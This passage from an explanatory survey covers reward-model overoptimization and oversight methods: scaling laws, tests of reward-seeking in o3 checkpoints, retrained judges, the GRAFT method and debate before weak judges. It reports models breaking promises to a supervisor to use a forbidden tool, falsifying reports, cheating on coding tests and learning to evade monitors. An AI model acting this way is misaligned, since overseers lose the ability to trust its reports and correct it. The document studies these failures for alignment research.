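where d is now the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original models, and α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best of 150 answers has a true score of about 1.0, but the best of 60,000 has a score of only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

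Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after extra length stops helping. Ordinary random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, half of any gain in the proxy's score is a gain in the true score, so the true score keeps rising.

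Overoptimization also occurs when a model is trained directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgments and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits this kind of training.

Collecting more comparisons in advance helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the average gain in true score is at most

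σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence from the original model, σ is the spread of true scores among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.1 and K is large, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.1σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 4.7σ, so 500 times as many labels raise it by only half.

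Aouad and colleagues tested this over the same range of M. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best true score rose roughly in proportion to √(ln M), although ln M fitted almost as well. The trend persisted when random noise flipped a third of the labels, which is consistent with the theory of random label noise. The limit applies to comparisons that developers choose in advance, not to labels collected as the model changes.

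### Models that learn what the grader wants

The models in these experiments did not need any knowledge of what was judging them. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas could fail for more capable models, which might actively manipulate the proxy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a step toward such manipulation. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs.

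A model that seeks reward and one that does what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped.

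They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish. They did this for two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It was also much larger for the late checkpoint in a second test that gave the model a reason to falsify a report.

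Højmark and colleagues tested whether the late checkpoint had simply learned from the documents better. They used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, on which four authorities conflicted: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference, while its choices between the other authorities changed much less. A general improvement in learning from documents is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the increase was unclear on some tests.

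The method also detected reward-seeking in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. When the documents reversed the grader's preferred coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version trained to cheat shifted by 86 points.

The evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one model family. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents extensively to get reliable results, and they caution that a negative result on a new model could mean that the method needs adjusting. The Olmo result could also mean that reinforcement learning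 does not always have this effect.

### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Developers often respond to a shortcut by adding training cases where the shortcut fails. For example, they can correct a model that has learned to prefer long answers by adding cases where short answers earn more reward. This may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns reward on the new cases too.

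Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, presents the same hypothesis based on a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough.

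A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, split evenly across the environments, and each update makes a successful strategy 1.02 times as likely relative to the alternatives. A trick that works in one environment benefits only from updates in that environment, while reward-seeking benefits from all of them. With one environment, neither gains on the other. With two, reward-seeking gets 500 more updates than each trick and gains on it by a factor of 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. With ten, the factor is 1.02⁹⁰⁰, or about 55 million. If each trick started out a million times as likely as reward-seeking, it would still be ahead after training in two environments but not in ten.

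The calculation assumes that both strategies earn the same reward and that reward-seeking has some chance of appearing at the start. In a toy experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that traits spread when they were correlated with reward, even though the reward function did not include them, but that a trait that appeared in none of the outputs could not spread.

### Fresh labels and retrained judges

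The most direct remedy is to get true labels for a random sample of the model's current outputs. In the approval example, suppose experts examine 27 approved outputs and find no good ones. If 16% of approved outputs were still good, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Fresh labels restore the assumption that the labeled cases come from the distribution where the judge is used. The overseer can also use them to measure the judge's new error directly, and so no longer needs a bound that depends on λ. But the overseer has to repeat the check as the model changes, and someone must be able to determine the true labels.

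The overseer can also use fresh labels to retrain the judge. Gao and colleagues calculated what this would achieve if developers divided reinforcement learning into k equal stages and trained a new reward model before each one. Under their assumptions, the final true score is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

With d = 10, α = 1 and β = 0.3, the score is 3.1 with one reward model, 7.9 with five and 10 with ten. Each doubling of k adds 2.1, so each further gain of that size requires twice as many rounds of labeling. Gao and colleagues did not test this experimentally. The formula assumes that α and β stay constant, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

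Retraining restores the match between the judge's training data and the outputs it has to judge, but it requires correct labels for those outputs. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the larger reward model's labels were correct by definition. But if human labelers believe the fabricated test report, the new judge will learn to accept it too.

Using a monitor to penalise cheating can make the shift worse. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that catches cheating early in training may miss it later, because the model learns from the penalties to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect. Their method, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters instead of penalising the cheating. Developers remove these parameters after training.

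This is meant to stop the monitor's verdicts from pushing the model towards the monitor's blind spots. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, it prevented cheating, including some that the monitors could not detect. The models still learned the intended task.

### Debate before a weak judge

An overseer can help the judge evaluate each new output instead of retraining the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a form of debate in which a strong model proposes an answer and argues for it. A critic, played by the same model, then agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge sees only the proposer's answer and argument.

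The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers a program could check. Elasky and colleagues used a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
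| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and changed little how often the judge rejected right ones. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same gain.

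Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings and the successful ones were also the most capable.

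When debate works, it helps restore the judge's edge over random guessing on whatever the proposer submits. A fixed judge keeps the same blind spots, but a critic as capable as the proposer can look for flaws in each new answer. Boosting requires a similar edge on every distribution of examples, but in debate the critic has to supply it. The judge gains nothing if the critic shares the proposer's blind spot or finds a flaw and doesn't report it.

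When good outputs are rare, a judge may still approve mostly bad outputs even after its accuracy improves. Suppose 1% of outputs are good, the judge approves 95% of those, and debate reduces its approval of bad outputs from 20% to 11%. The share of approved outputs that are good rises only from 4.6% to 8%.

Elasky and colleagues measured the accuracy of the verdicts but did not train any model on them, so their results do not show whether debate would keep working as the proposer learned which answers survive criticism. A critic rewarded during training for persuading the judge might also learn to raise convincing objections to correct answers.
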